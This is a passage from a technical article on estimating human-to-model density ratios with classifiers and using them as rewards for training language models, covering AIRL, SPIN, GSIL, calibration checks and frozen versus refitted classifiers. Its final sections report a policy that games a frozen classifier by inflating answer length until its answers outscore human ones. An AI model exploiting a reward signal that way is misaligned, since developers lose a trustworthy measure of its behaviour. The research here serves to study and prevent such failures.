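where the second ratio compares how often the demonstrators and the policy reach the state. Demonstrators reach the wrong explanation three times as often as the policy, so if answers are of equal length, every token after the mistake gets an extra 1.10. The score for single steps therefore does depend on the policy until training converges. Scores for whole answers avoid this, because both sources start from the same prompts.

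### Rewards that survive a change of environment

The advantage is a poor reward to reuse in a different environment. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward does not change the best policy, where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on later rewards and Φ is any function of the state. One cannot tell from demonstrations whether a recovered reward contains such a *shaping* term.

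Fu and colleagues give a three-state example. From state S, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B, and both states lead back to S. The true reward is +1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B. A reward of +1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b produces the same behaviour. If the destinations are then swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent maximizing the second reward still chooses a and receives a true reward of −1 every round.

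Their full method therefore splits the score into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h is meant to absorb the shaping, leaving g as a reward that depends only on the state. Provably, g equals the true reward and h equals the value V, each up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and the environment meets a condition called decomposability.

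The cleanest test used random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 for any action in state 0 and zero elsewhere. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead. The researchers then drew new transition probabilities and trained a new policy on each reward. The state-only reward produced the optimal policy, while the other produced a policy only slightly better than acting at random.

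In a harder test, a four-legged robot learned a reward for running and then had to move with two legs shrunk and disabled. The state-only reward led to a score of 130, against 316 with the true reward and −59 for a policy copied over from GAIL. However, restricting the reward lowers performance when nothing changes. On the simulated HalfCheetah robot, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840.

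### Decomposability for text

Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some third state can lead to both in one step. If s₁ is linked to s₂ and s₂ to s₃, then s₁ is also linked to s₃. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked to one another.

A tree of prefixes fails this condition. Each prefix has exactly one parent, the same text without its last token, so it is linked only to the other continuations of that parent. "Because the" and "Since the" have different parents, so no chain of links connects them.

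The failure makes g arbitrary. Without discounting, setting g to zero and h(s) to the log-probability that a human answer begins with s reproduces every score exactly:

h(s′) − h(s) = ln p_H(a|s)

The recovered reward is then zero everywhere. A developer can rule this out by fixing h at zero for every finished answer. This determines each answer's total reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, but not how that total is divided among the tokens. Making g depend only on the state hardly helps, because the state is the prefix, which already contains every earlier token.

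One possible fix is to treat all finished answers as a single state. If a writer could stop after any prefix, this state links every prefix except the prompt alone. But a state-only reward must then be the same for stopping as for continuing, which rules out the usual reward for the finished answer. The estimate would also depend on how often people stop mid-sentence, which they almost never do.

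Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider decomposability too restrictive and hard to verify. They propose instead that P − I must have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy and I is the identity matrix. They present this condition as necessary and sufficient, but a small text example shows that it is not sufficient. Suppose every answer has three tokens and ends in the same state. P − I then has the required rank. Yet adding 1 to the reward at the prompt and subtracting 1 at each state immediately after the first token leaves every answer's total reward unchanged. The two rewards therefore lead to the same behaviour and cannot be told apart from demonstrations.

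These failures matter less for text than for robots, because appending a token to a prefix always has the same result. A developer who wants one score per answer needs only the total reward for its tokens. How that reward is divided among the tokens would matter in a conversation, where the user's replies are part of the environment and can change.

Many methods described as using AIRL's reward take only the formula ln D − ln(1 − D), not the structure of its classifier. *TAD* draws this distinction explicitly. Its classifier is an ordinary network that takes joint positions as input and doesn't include the policy's probability, g or h. The student controller can compute the probability of its actions but not of the resulting joint positions, so there is no known density to subtract. *TAD*'s reward therefore remains a log density ratio and changes as the student learns.

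### Training the classifier to train the policy

Finn and colleagues' f can be any network. If it is instead the log-probability of a second language model π_θ, the classifier becomes

D(x, y) = σ(ln π_θ(y|x) − ln π_t(y|x))

where π_t is the fixed model that supplied the negatives. A language model's probabilities already sum to 1, so there is no partition function to estimate. The loss is lowest when π_θ equals p_H. Training the classifier has then produced a new policy, with no reinforcement learning. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) introduced this objective for image models, with a pretrained model as π_t. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) applies it to models that write text by removing noise over several steps.

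*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, the earlier method based on pairs. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a post-training software toolkit, sets out the procedure. The current model answers each prompt in the fine-tuning data, then trains on the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, with the human answer as the preferred one and its own as the rejected one. After each round, the trained model replaces the old one as the source of rejected answers. In the original experiments, one round matched DPO training on 62,000 new examples, and a second round surpassed it on most of the benchmarks.

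Xiao and colleagues derive GSIL, their two-label method, from KL(π_θ‖p_H), which they rewrite as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward ln(p_H/π_t) and a KL penalty of weight 1 for moving away from π_t. The best policy for such a problem is proportional to π_t times the exponential of the reward. Here that product is p_H, which already sums to 1, so the solution needs no normalising constant. This is why GSIL can use two-label losses as well as pairs.

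Both methods multiply the log ratio by a constant β, and GSIL also adds a constant γ (not the discount above):

logit = β [ln π_θ(y|x) − ln π_t(y|x)] + γ

In these methods β scales the classifier's logit, although in DPO it originates as the weight of a KL penalty. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the optimum is the human distribution. With a smaller β, π_θ has to move further to produce the same logit, so the optimum goes past it. For SPIN's pairwise loss it is

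π_θ proportional to π_t × r^(1/β)

| Policy for the sky question | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human distribution, and both optima at β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| SPIN's loss, β = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| GSIL's loss, β = 0.5 and γ = 0 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

At β = 0.5, both losses make the typo and the wrong answer more common than they are among people. The two-label loss overshoots less because it also fixes the level of the scores. A second fully trained round of SPIN would overshoot in the other direction and return exactly to the original policy. Real runs stop long before the optimum, so β also controls how far each round goes.

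Xiao and colleagues found that small values of β and larger values of γ usually worked better. Two further rounds of training raised their model's score on the coding benchmark to 42.2%, but its mathematics score barely changed and then fell to 30.5%, which they attribute to possible overfitting. Accurate ratio estimation may not explain the method's advantage over SPIN. A version with the hinge loss, which does not recover the ratio, also outperformed SPIN, solving 30.6% of the mathematics problems and 32.3% of the coding problems.

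### Fine-tuning as reward learning

If ln p_H is a reward and supervised fine-tuning estimates ln p_H, then a fine-tuned model already contains a reward. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove a version of this for single tokens. They show that the fine-tuning loss is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method that infers a reward by fitting the values of actions. For a fine-tuned model π_SFT,

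ln π_SFT(a|s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where r(s, a) is here the reward for a token, not the density ratio. When one adds this up over an answer, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. With the value after the last token set to zero, what remains is the total reward minus V at the prompt, the same prompt constant as before.

The equivalence offers no improvement by itself. If a developer trains a policy to maximise ln π_SFT plus entropy, the best policy is π_SFT. Without the entropy term, the policy concentrates on the likeliest answers and, because log-probabilities are never positive, tends towards short ones. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

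reward for a token = ln π_SFT(a|s) − ln π_half(a|s)

They describe the subtraction as a way to cancel the length bias and measure what the model learned in the second half. The subtraction also changes which answers score highest. If the halfway model were the original policy for the sky question and the final model matched the demonstrators, the total reward would again be ln r, and B would rank first instead of A. This reward is a log density ratio between two models, much like Sun and van der Schaar's comparison of a fine-tuned model with its starting point.

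Li and colleagues tested the reward on four base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with 100,000 demonstrations. A judge model, GPT-4o, compared the answers with those of the fine-tuned model on three sets of prompts:

| Training method | Win rate against the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned log-probability minus the checkpoint's | 55% to 67% |
| Fine-tuned log-probability alone | 40% to 51% |
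| GSIL | 53% to 61% |
| SPIN | 51% to 59% |

The second row is the closest test of ln p_H as a reward for language models. In 11 of its 12 comparisons, training on the estimated human log-likelihood made the model worse. The runs used a KL weight of only 0.00001, so almost nothing held the policy near its starting point. The result is evidence against maximising the score without an entropy term or a strong penalty, but it does not test the combination required by Finn and colleagues' argument.

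A checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning worked best on all four models. Earlier checkpoints gave large, noisy rewards, and late ones left almost no difference to reward.

Li and colleagues also prove that a gain on an approximate reward carries over to the true one if it exceeds twice the maximum answer length times the largest error on any token. With their limit of 1,024 tokens and an error of 0.01 per token, that threshold is about 20 units of log-probability, so the guarantee is weak for long answers.

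Rewarding each token separately helped in practice. When the researchers gave the same total reward only at the end of the answer, Mistral-7B's win rates fell from 59–61% to 47–50%, though the drop was much smaller for the other three models. In one example, they changed a correct multiplier in an arithmetic solution from 1.2 to 2.2. The reward fell sharply at the altered digit and changed little elsewhere.

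## Checking whether a trained classifier has found the ratio

The formulas so far describe the best possible classifier. A developer cannot compute p_H, so they cannot directly check how close a trained classifier comes to it. Accuracy is easy to measure, but a classifier can be nearly perfect on accuracy while its estimate of the ratio is wrong by orders of magnitude.

### Why high accuracy proves little

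Suppose texts come in two kinds, with log ratios of 10 and −10. People write the first kind 99.995% of the time, and the policy writes the second kind equally often. A classifier with logits of 10 and −10 gives the correct log ratios and has an average loss of 0.0005. One with logits of 20 and −20 overstates the first ratio by a factor of 22,000, yet its loss is 0.0009 and its accuracy is the same. With 1,000 training texts from each source, there is a 91% chance that every human text is of the first kind and every policy text is of the second. In that case, logits of larger magnitude always give a lower training loss.

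Choi and colleagues work through a continuous case with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred at m and −m. The log ratio at a point x is 2mx, so logistic regression should learn a weight of 2m. But if every sample falls on its own curve's side of zero, training pushes the weight towards infinity. At m = 5 the correct weight is 10, but with 10,000 samples from each curve, the chance that any falls on the wrong side is about 0.6%. When none does, the final weight depends mostly on when the developer stops training and on any penalty for large weights. The number of samples needed for some to fall on the wrong side grows exponentially with m².

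*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) introduced the name "density chasm". They tried to estimate the ratio between a bell curve of width 10⁻⁶ and one of width 1. Their classifier had a single parameter and could represent the true ratio exactly, and they found the best value by grid search. With 10,000 samples the estimate was still far off. The broad curve's nearest sample to the centre is typically about 10⁻⁴ away, or a hundred widths of the narrow curve, so the data barely constrain how fast the ratio falls between the narrow curve and that sample.

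In this experiment, an exponential increase in the number of samples reduced the error only linearly. Rhodes and colleagues found that classifiers usually estimate the ratio well when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats and often fail badly above that. The threshold is approximate, since the two curves in their own example are just 13.3 nats apart. They also cite a theoretical result that KL estimates of this type are tight only if the sample size is exponential in the number of nats, and e²⁰ is about 485 million.

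### The gap between human and model text

The KL divergence between whole answers is the sum of the average per-token terms. A gap of 0.1 nats per token is hardly noticeable in any one word, but over 500 tokens it adds up to 50 nats, the same as the gap between Choi and colleagues' curves at m = 5.

*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin et al., 2020) used a classifier to correct a language model's probabilities for 40-token continuations of news articles. The correction lowered the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) from 17.57 to about 14, an improvement of 0.23 nats per token, or 9 nats over the continuation. The improvement cannot exceed KL(p_H‖π), so that divergence was at least 9 nats. At the same rate, it would pass 20 nats in fewer than 100 tokens. The language model had only 203 million parameters, so the rate for a current policy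 could be quite different.

Sampling settings can make the problem worse. Suppose the policy samples only from its likeliest tokens, and 1% of the tokens people write fall outside that set. Then 99.3% of 500-token human answers contain at least one token that the policy cannot produce, so their log ratio is infinite. In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of density ratios for sequences, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe how such local gaps compound with length. They state that a single gap makes the two distributions mutually singular, meaning that they have no texts in common. That is too strong, since the policy can still produce 0.7% of the human answers in this example.

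Rhodes and colleagues' threshold comes from bell curves and images. Pretraining on text may let a classifier that starts from a language model handle a wider gap, but a developer would have to test this.

### Crossing the gap in steps

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy, telescoping, places a chain of intermediate distributions between the two sources. The developer trains a classifier on each neighbouring pair and adds up the logits:

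ln(p₀/p_m) = ln(p₀/p₁) + ln(p₁/p₂) + … + ln(p_{m−1}/p_m)

The two distributions in each pair are hard to tell apart, so their ratio is easier to estimate. In the experiment with the two bell curves, telescoping did better with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. In a test with 320 variables, it stayed accurate up to 80 nats.

For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues build the intermediate items by taking the first few parts from one source and the rest from the other. This worked on grids of characters with a gap of about 35 nats. With text, it would join the beginning of one answer to the end of an unrelated one, and a classifier could easily detect the join. A more natural chain would have a person write the first k tokens and the policy finish the answer. The log ratio between neighbours is then the sum of the per-token terms for the tokens whose author differs between them.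 With a step every 50 tokens, a gap of 50 nats becomes ten gaps of 5.

Errors in the logits also add up, so if each of the ten is 0.5 too high, the final ratio is 148 times too large. Each classifier also has to score every text after training on only one pair of distributions. In the chain above, the fifth classifier is trained only on answers that open with 200 or 250 human tokens, but it then has to score answers that the policy wrote from the start.

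Rhodes and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch but did not find it harmful in their experiments. All three later coauthored *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023), which found that the mismatch can be harmful. They linked two well-separated bell curves through three intermediate ones. Each of the four classifiers was accurate on its own training distribution, but both the individual classifiers and their sum were inaccurate on samples from the two original curves. Yadin, Elata and Michaeli (2024) report in *Classification Diffusion Models* that telescoping modelled handwritten digits but failed on small colour photographs. They attribute the failure to both the mismatch and accumulated errors.

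Srivastava and colleagues replace the chain with a single classifier that has one class for each distribution, including the intermediate ones. The log ratio is the difference between its scores for the two original classes, by the same argument as for two labels. This holds wherever at least one class has nonzero probability. Training uses samples from all the classes for every score, which removes the mismatch. The intermediate distributions have to overlap with both originals.

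Yadin and colleagues' results suggest a weakness in this approach too. They trained a classifier to predict the level of noise in an image, with one class per level. Under cross-entropy alone, its probabilities were accurate only for levels close to the correct one. Computing the log ratio for a human text requires an accurate score for the policy's class, which may be far from the correct label. Yadin and colleagues corrected the problem in their classifier by adding a second loss on its gradient with respect to the image, but tokens are discrete and have no such gradient.

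### Changing the space, and recent work on text

Another remedy is Choi and colleagues' invertible map, described earlier, which they report gives more accurate ratios. Srivastava and colleagues object that an invertible map cannot bring two distributions any closer, and say that the method did not work well on their problems. They are right about the divergence, because the map leaves the ratio at every point the same. Any benefit must come from making the ratio an easier function for the classifier to learn. The maps also require continuous data.

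Researchers still treat the problem as open. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) lists three recent ways to bridge the gap between the two distributions: classifiers over intermediate distributions, continuous paths, and shared invertible maps. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) develops the continuous version of telescoping and gives theoretical guarantees that earlier work lacked. However, its method relies on Gaussian distributions along the path, which do not apply directly to tokens.

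The closest recent work on text concerns diffusion language models, which write by gradually removing noise or filling in masked tokens:

- *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) trains a classifier to separate a student model's partly masked texts from its teacher's. The reward is the average logit over the masked positions.
- *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* compares real and generated texts after adding the same amount of noise to both.
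- *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (2024) separates real text from a model's attempt to restore it, at every noise level.

Noise hides some of the differences between two sources, so these comparisons are easier to estimate than one between finished texts. But each method uses the ratio at a given noise level directly, rather than combining the levels into a ratio for the finished answer, so these methods do not test telescoping.

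### What a restricted classifier estimates

A developer can also avoid the chasm by discarding information. The eight features that Wiliński and colleagues use overlap far more between the two sources than full texts would. The classifier then estimates the density ratio of those features, and its functional form limits how accurate the estimate can be. Among the ratios the classifier can represent, minimizing cross-entropy selects the one with the smallest Bregman divergence from the true ratio, averaged over the policy's answers.

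For their logistic regression, as mentioned earlier, an output of 0.5 for every answer is optimal exactly when each of the 44 terms (the features, their squares and their pairwise products) has the same average in both sources. The proof is short. When all the weights are zero, raising the weight on a term u changes the training objective at the rate

½ (E_human[u] − E_policy[u])

If this is zero for every term, no change to the weights improves the objective, because the objective is concave.

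Suppose the classifier scores each answer using only a weighted sum of its length and squared length. People write answers of 100 or 300 tokens, half of each. The policy writes 200 tokens half the time, and 59 or 341 tokens a quarter of the time each. Both sources have an average length of 200 and an average squared length of about 50,000, so the trained classifier outputs about 0.5 for everything. No human answer has the same length as any of the policy's, so a more flexible classifier could separate them perfectly. When a restricted classifier can't tell the sources apart, the developer can conclude only that the averages of the features it uses match.

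Theoretical guarantees usually don't cover this case. In *Adaptive Learning of Density Ratios in RKHS*, Zellinger, Kindermann and Pereverzyev (2023) prove that the error of several ratio estimators shrinks at a known rate as data accumulate, but they assume that the model can represent the best solution and that the sample is large enough.

### Checks that need only samples

Several checks require nothing beyond fresh human and model answers to prompts that the classifier has not seen. For the sky question, four classifiers would give these results:

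| Classifier | Average loss | Average ratio over the policy's answers | Calibrated | Reduction in KL from reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.579 | 1 | yes | 0.52 |
| Logits twice too large | 0.635 | 2.68 | no | 0.06 |
| Detects only whether an answer is long | 0.634 | 1 | yes | 0.20 |
| Always outputs 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 | yes | 0 |

The classifier with doubled logits and the one that detects only length have almost the same loss, though their faults are very different. A developer could detect either fault from the loss only by knowing that the minimum is 0.579, and no one knows the minimum for real text.

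**The average ratio.** The ratio should average 1 over the policy's answers. To check this, the developer samples answers from the policy, exponentiates the classifier's logits and takes the mean. An average of 2.68 shows that something is wrong, but an average of 1 doesn't show that the ratio is right, since a classifier that always outputs 0.5 also gives an average of 1. Some estimators, including one reviewed in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields*, enforce this condition during training, so the check reveals little about them.

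Even a perfect classifier can fail this check on long answers. For the sky question, the average squared ratio over the policy's answers is 2.68, so about 170 answers are enough to estimate the mean ratio with a standard error of 0.1. Chen and colleagues show that for independent steps, the average squared ratio is the one-step value raised to the power of the number of steps. An answer covering ten such questions would have an average squared ratio of about 19,000, and estimating the mean ratio with the same precision would take 1.9 million samples. For Choi and colleagues' curves at m = 5, the average ratio over 10,000 samples would almost certainly be below one in a million, because the sample would miss the rare values that bring the true average up to 1.

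Deng and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they estimated the same average for their model. They calculated a lower and an upper estimate of its logarithm, and the upper one became stable only after about 20,000 samples. They caution that the two can agree and still be biased. At the last token they could avoid sampling by summing over all 50,096 entries in the vocabulary, and the estimates there agreed well with the exact values. A developer whose classifier reads partial answers can similarly sum over the vocabulary at any token to check that the next-token ratio, averaged over the policy's probabilities, is 1. After "Because" in the sky example, the average is 0.923 × 0.83 + 0.077 × 3 ≈ 1.

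**Calibration.** If the classes are balanced, about 90% of the held-out texts that get an output of about 0.9 should be human. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) describes the log-likelihood-ratio cost, a measure from speaker verification and forensic science. This cost is the cross-entropy of a set of log ratios at even prior odds, and it splits into a calibration term and a discrimination term. With the doubled logits, the entire excess of 0.06 over the ideal loss is calibration error, and halving the logits removes it. With the length-only classifier, the excess comes entirely from lost discrimination, so rescaling the logits can't reduce it.

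Calibration is hard to check where the logits are large in magnitude. At a logit of −10, only one text in 22,000 should be human, so a test set of a few thousand texts is too small to distinguish −10 from −20.

**The gain from reweighting.** If one multiplies the policy's probabilities by the estimated ratio r̂ and rescales them to sum to 1, the result should be closer to the human distribution. Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, derive the change in KL divergence, which is a reduction of

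E_human[ln r̂] − ln E_policy[r̂]

The gain can't exceed KL(p_H‖π), which is 0.52 for the sky question, and it reaches that limit only when r̂ is proportional to the true ratio. The gain is the only column in the table that separates all four classifiers by a wide margin, and a higher value is always better. Its weakness is that the average in the second term tends to be too low when the sample is small, which overstates the gain.

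### Replacing the demonstrators with a language model

None of these checks compares the estimate with the true ratio. To make that comparison, the developer can replace the demonstrators with a second language model. The developer samples answers from it, trains the same type of classifier on the same amount of data, and computes the true log ratio by passing each answer through both models. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) uses this calculation to compare a base model with a deployed variant, and clips the log ratio to between −50 and 50 before exponentiating it. When checking the classifier, the developer should leave the log ratio unclipped, because the large values are most in doubt.

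The classifier's logits should lie on a line of slope 1 through the origin when plotted against the true log ratios. A slope below 1 means the classifier understates large ratios. Repeating the test with answers of 20, 100 and 500 tokens shows the length at which the estimates become inaccurate. Plotting several of the policy's answers to the same prompt is also useful, because reinforcement learning depends on the differences among them.

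The stand-in's text should differ from the policy's about as much as human text does. A copy of the policy fine-tuned on the demonstrations is convenient, but it probably shares more habits with the policy than people do, which would make the test too easy. A classifier that fails the test is unlikely to do better with human text, but one that passes may still fail on human text because people vary in ways that language models do not.

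### Reweighted samples as a test

The developer can also sample from the reweighted distribution and read the results. To do this, they draw many answers from the policy, then draw again from that pool with probability proportional to r̂. With the ideal ratio and a large pool, the four answers to the sky question would appear in their human proportions. With real text, the developer can compare the reweighted answers with held-out human ones on properties such as length, error rate and repeated phrases.

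Grover and colleagues applied this test to image generators. They measured how far generated images were from real ones using a standard score, the Fréchet inception distance. A second set of real images scored 5.2. Reweighting improved one generator's score from 58.7 to 55.8 and another's from 20.4 to 17.3, so the classifier had learned something about the ratio but was far from finding it. It gave some reasonable images very low weights, possibly because a tiny blurred speck revealed that they were generated. Grover and colleagues suggest that a remaining mismatch is a sign that the developer needs a stronger classifier or more real data.

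Deng and colleagues' experiment is the corresponding test for text. Their residual energy-based model multiplies a fixed language model's probability by the exponential of a classifier's logit:

P(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(logit) / Z(x)

With an ideal classifier, Z(x) is 1 and P is the human distribution.

Some of the improvement in perplexity came from the classifier's additional parameters and its pretraining on outside data. An ordinary language model with 408 million parameters, twice as many as the base model, had a perplexity of 15.74 on the news articles. But a classifier with 125 million parameters and no outside data lowered the base model's perplexity to about 14.6. The classifier could read each continuation in both directions, which a model that generates text from left to right cannot do.

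To generate text, the researchers drew 10,000 continuations from the base model and resampled from them. Raters preferred the results to the base model's ordinary output in 56% to 59% of cases, depending on the classifier. The difference in average log-probability between human text and a model's own samples fell from 21.64 under the base model to 6.20 under the corrected model, a reduction of only about 70%. These averages must match for the two distributions to agree, but matching averages don't guarantee agreement. The corrected samples also still repeated phrases more often than people do.

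Resampling can only choose among texts that the policy has already written. Deng and colleagues warn that if the base model is weak, finding a realistic text could take an impractical number of samples. The classifier also learns less in that case, because it can lower its loss just by recognising the model's obvious faults. Its logits then mostly identify the worst samples and contain little information about which of the better ones resemble human writing.

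## Training a model against the ratio: frozen and refitted classifiers

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, which is the denominator of the density ratio. A developer can keep the original classifier, whose scores are still based on the policy before training, or retrain it as the policy changes. The two choices have different optima, and in experiments they have sometimes produced very different models.

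### How the reward moves with the policy

Suppose that training moves the sky policy to a new distribution while the demonstrators stay as they were:

| Answer | Human | Original policy | Best logit | New policy | Best logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and correct | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| B: correct but casual, with a typo | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.79 | 0.60 | −0.69 |
| C: confidently wrong | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0 |
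| D: correct and thorough | 0.05 | 0.30 | −1.79 | 0.05 | 0 |

The logits of A and B change sign. B scored highest when the policy rarely produced it, and it scores lowest now that the policy produces it twice as often as people do.

A frozen classifier would not detect this. Under the original logits, the policy's average reward rises from −0.50 to 1.11, while the demonstrators' own answers average 0.52, so the policy's answers score as more human than theirs. Under the refitted logits, the policy's average is −0.23, which is −KL(π‖p_H). The policy has moved closer to the demonstrators overall, but it has overshot on B.

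When the policy matches the demonstrators, the optimal classifier's logit is zero for every sample, but a trained classifier's logits would still differ slightly between samples because of estimation error. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their mean reward and, in its usual form, divides by their standard deviation. The division turns rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 into 1 and −1, so noise can produce updates as large as those from a real difference. Damani and colleagues leave out the division.

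The dependence on the policy also appears in language models. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) trained two students on the same GPT-5-Chat answers. One student's classifier used only fresh student answers as negatives, while the other's drew half its negatives from a store of earlier student answers. Both final classifiers scored the same eight answers to each of 128 new prompts. Their rankings within a prompt had an average correlation of 0.80, so they largely agreed but would have trained a policy somewhat differently. This was a single pair of classifiers, and some of the disagreement may be due to randomness in training.

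### The optimum for a frozen classifier

Let π₀ be the model that supplied the negatives, and r₀ = p_H/π₀ its density ratio. Suppose the classifier is exact, the reward is its frozen logit, and the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards π₀. The policy then maximises

Σ π(y|x) ln r₀(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Moving the reward inside the second logarithm gives

−β Σ π(y|x) ln [π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) r₀(x, y)^(1/β))]

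The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, so we divide it by its sum over all answers, Z(x), and call the result π*. The objective becomes

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the second term depends on the policy, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) [p_H(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]^(1/β) / Z(x)

At β = 1, the two factors of π₀ cancel and the optimum is the human distribution. The formula is the same as for SPIN's pairwise loss, so at β = 0.5 the policy overshoots in the same way, giving B with probability 0.67 and the wrong answer C with probability 0.17. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to B, the answer the original model most under-produced.

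Published runs use values of β far below 1. Wiliński and colleagues use 0.01, and Chi and colleagues use 0.001. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation makes the effective weight β times that standard deviation.

Wiliński and colleagues also use ln D as the reward instead of the logit, which replaces r₀^(1/β) with D^(1/β) in the formula. At β = 0.01 the exponent is 100, so the optimum raises the probability of an answer with D = 0.6, relative to one with D = 0.5, by a factor of about 83 million. For the sky question, no value of β makes this optimum match the human distribution. When β is as small as 0.01, the penalty does little to stop the policy from overshooting under a frozen reward, and how far the policy moves depends mostly on how long the developer trains it.

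### Refitting as an extra penalty

The refitted logit differs from the frozen one by a simple term:

ln [p_H/π] = ln r₀ − ln [π/π₀]

Averaged over the policy's answers, the last term is KL(π‖π₀). An exact classifier that the developer refits after every small update therefore acts like the frozen one plus a KL penalty of weight 1. The optimum is the frozen formula with 1 + β in place of β:

π*(y|x) proportional to p_H(y|x)^(1/(1+β)) × π₀(y|x)^(β/(1+β))

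| β | Frozen classifier: A, B, C, D | Refitted classifier: A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62, 0.14, 0.10, 0.14 | 0.63, 0.10, 0.08, 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.62, 0.14, 0.10, 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.16, 0.67, 0.17, 0.003 | 0.60, 0.19, 0.12, 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.999, 0.001, 0.00 | 0.53, 0.27, 0.14, 0.06 |

When the classifier is refitted during training, lowering β brings the policy closer to the demonstrators but never past them, whereas with a frozen classifier any β below 1 takes the policy past them.

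This result requires small updates between refits. If the developer instead trains the policy to its optimum each round, then refits the classifier and makes the new policy the reference, each round multiplies the log gap between policy and demonstrators, ln(π/p_H), by 1 − 1/β, apart from the normalising constant. At β = 2 the gap halves every round. At β = 0.5 it changes sign without shrinking, as in fully trained rounds of SPIN, and below 0.5 it changes sign and grows. The unstable story lengths that Damani and colleagues saw with a full-text classifier may be a mild case of this oscillation.

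### The PARED experiment

Wiliński and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of the two schedules, using their method, Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED). GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset twice, once for adults and once for children. Each audience has its own logistic regression on the eight features described earlier, and a single policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learns to write for both.

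At each step, the policy generates four answers to every prompt in the batch. The training program refits the regressions on the initial data and recent answers, gives each answer the reward ln D, and updates the policy. Refitting a logistic regression on so few features takes little compute, so the program can do it in full every time. The researchers saw no instability from alternating the two updates.

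They fine-tuned the policy on the demonstrations, then ran 1,250 steps of reinforcement learning with each schedule. A judge model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, compared the trained models' responses with those of the original Qwen model on 400 new prompts per audience. The win rates exclude ties.

| | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean answer length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
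| Held-out AUC near the end | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. When the judge compared the two trained policies directly, the refitted one won 84.2% of the decided comparisons.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the classifier scores a random demonstration above a random policy answer, with ties counting half. For the sky question, the original classifier has an AUC of 0.74 against the original policy and 0.34 against the new one. The best classifier for the new policy has an AUC of 0.68. An optimal classifier never has an AUC below 0.5, because reversing its ranking would raise the AUC. If the AUC is clearly below 0.5 on fresh text, the scores no longer estimate the current ratio, and the policy has learned to produce answers that tend to score higher than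 the demonstrations. In the frozen PARED run, a random demonstration scored above a random policy answer in about 8% of pairs.

The regression's weights show how the policy did it. With length measured in units of 2,048 tokens, the adult classifier had a weight of 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square, while the child classifier had weights of 3.75 and 0.88. Apart from interactions with other features, an increase in length from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds 2.4 to the adult logit and 2.1 to the child logit.

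To test the role of length, Wiliński and colleagues repeated the runs without it:

| Features | Starting model | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, with length | Fine-tuned | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Eight, with length | Original | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Seven, without length | Fine-tuned | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | Original | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Without length among the classifier's features, the frozen and refitted schedules barely differ. The failure came from length, which the model could exploit, rather than from freezing itself. The researchers judged the two feature sets in separate batches, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

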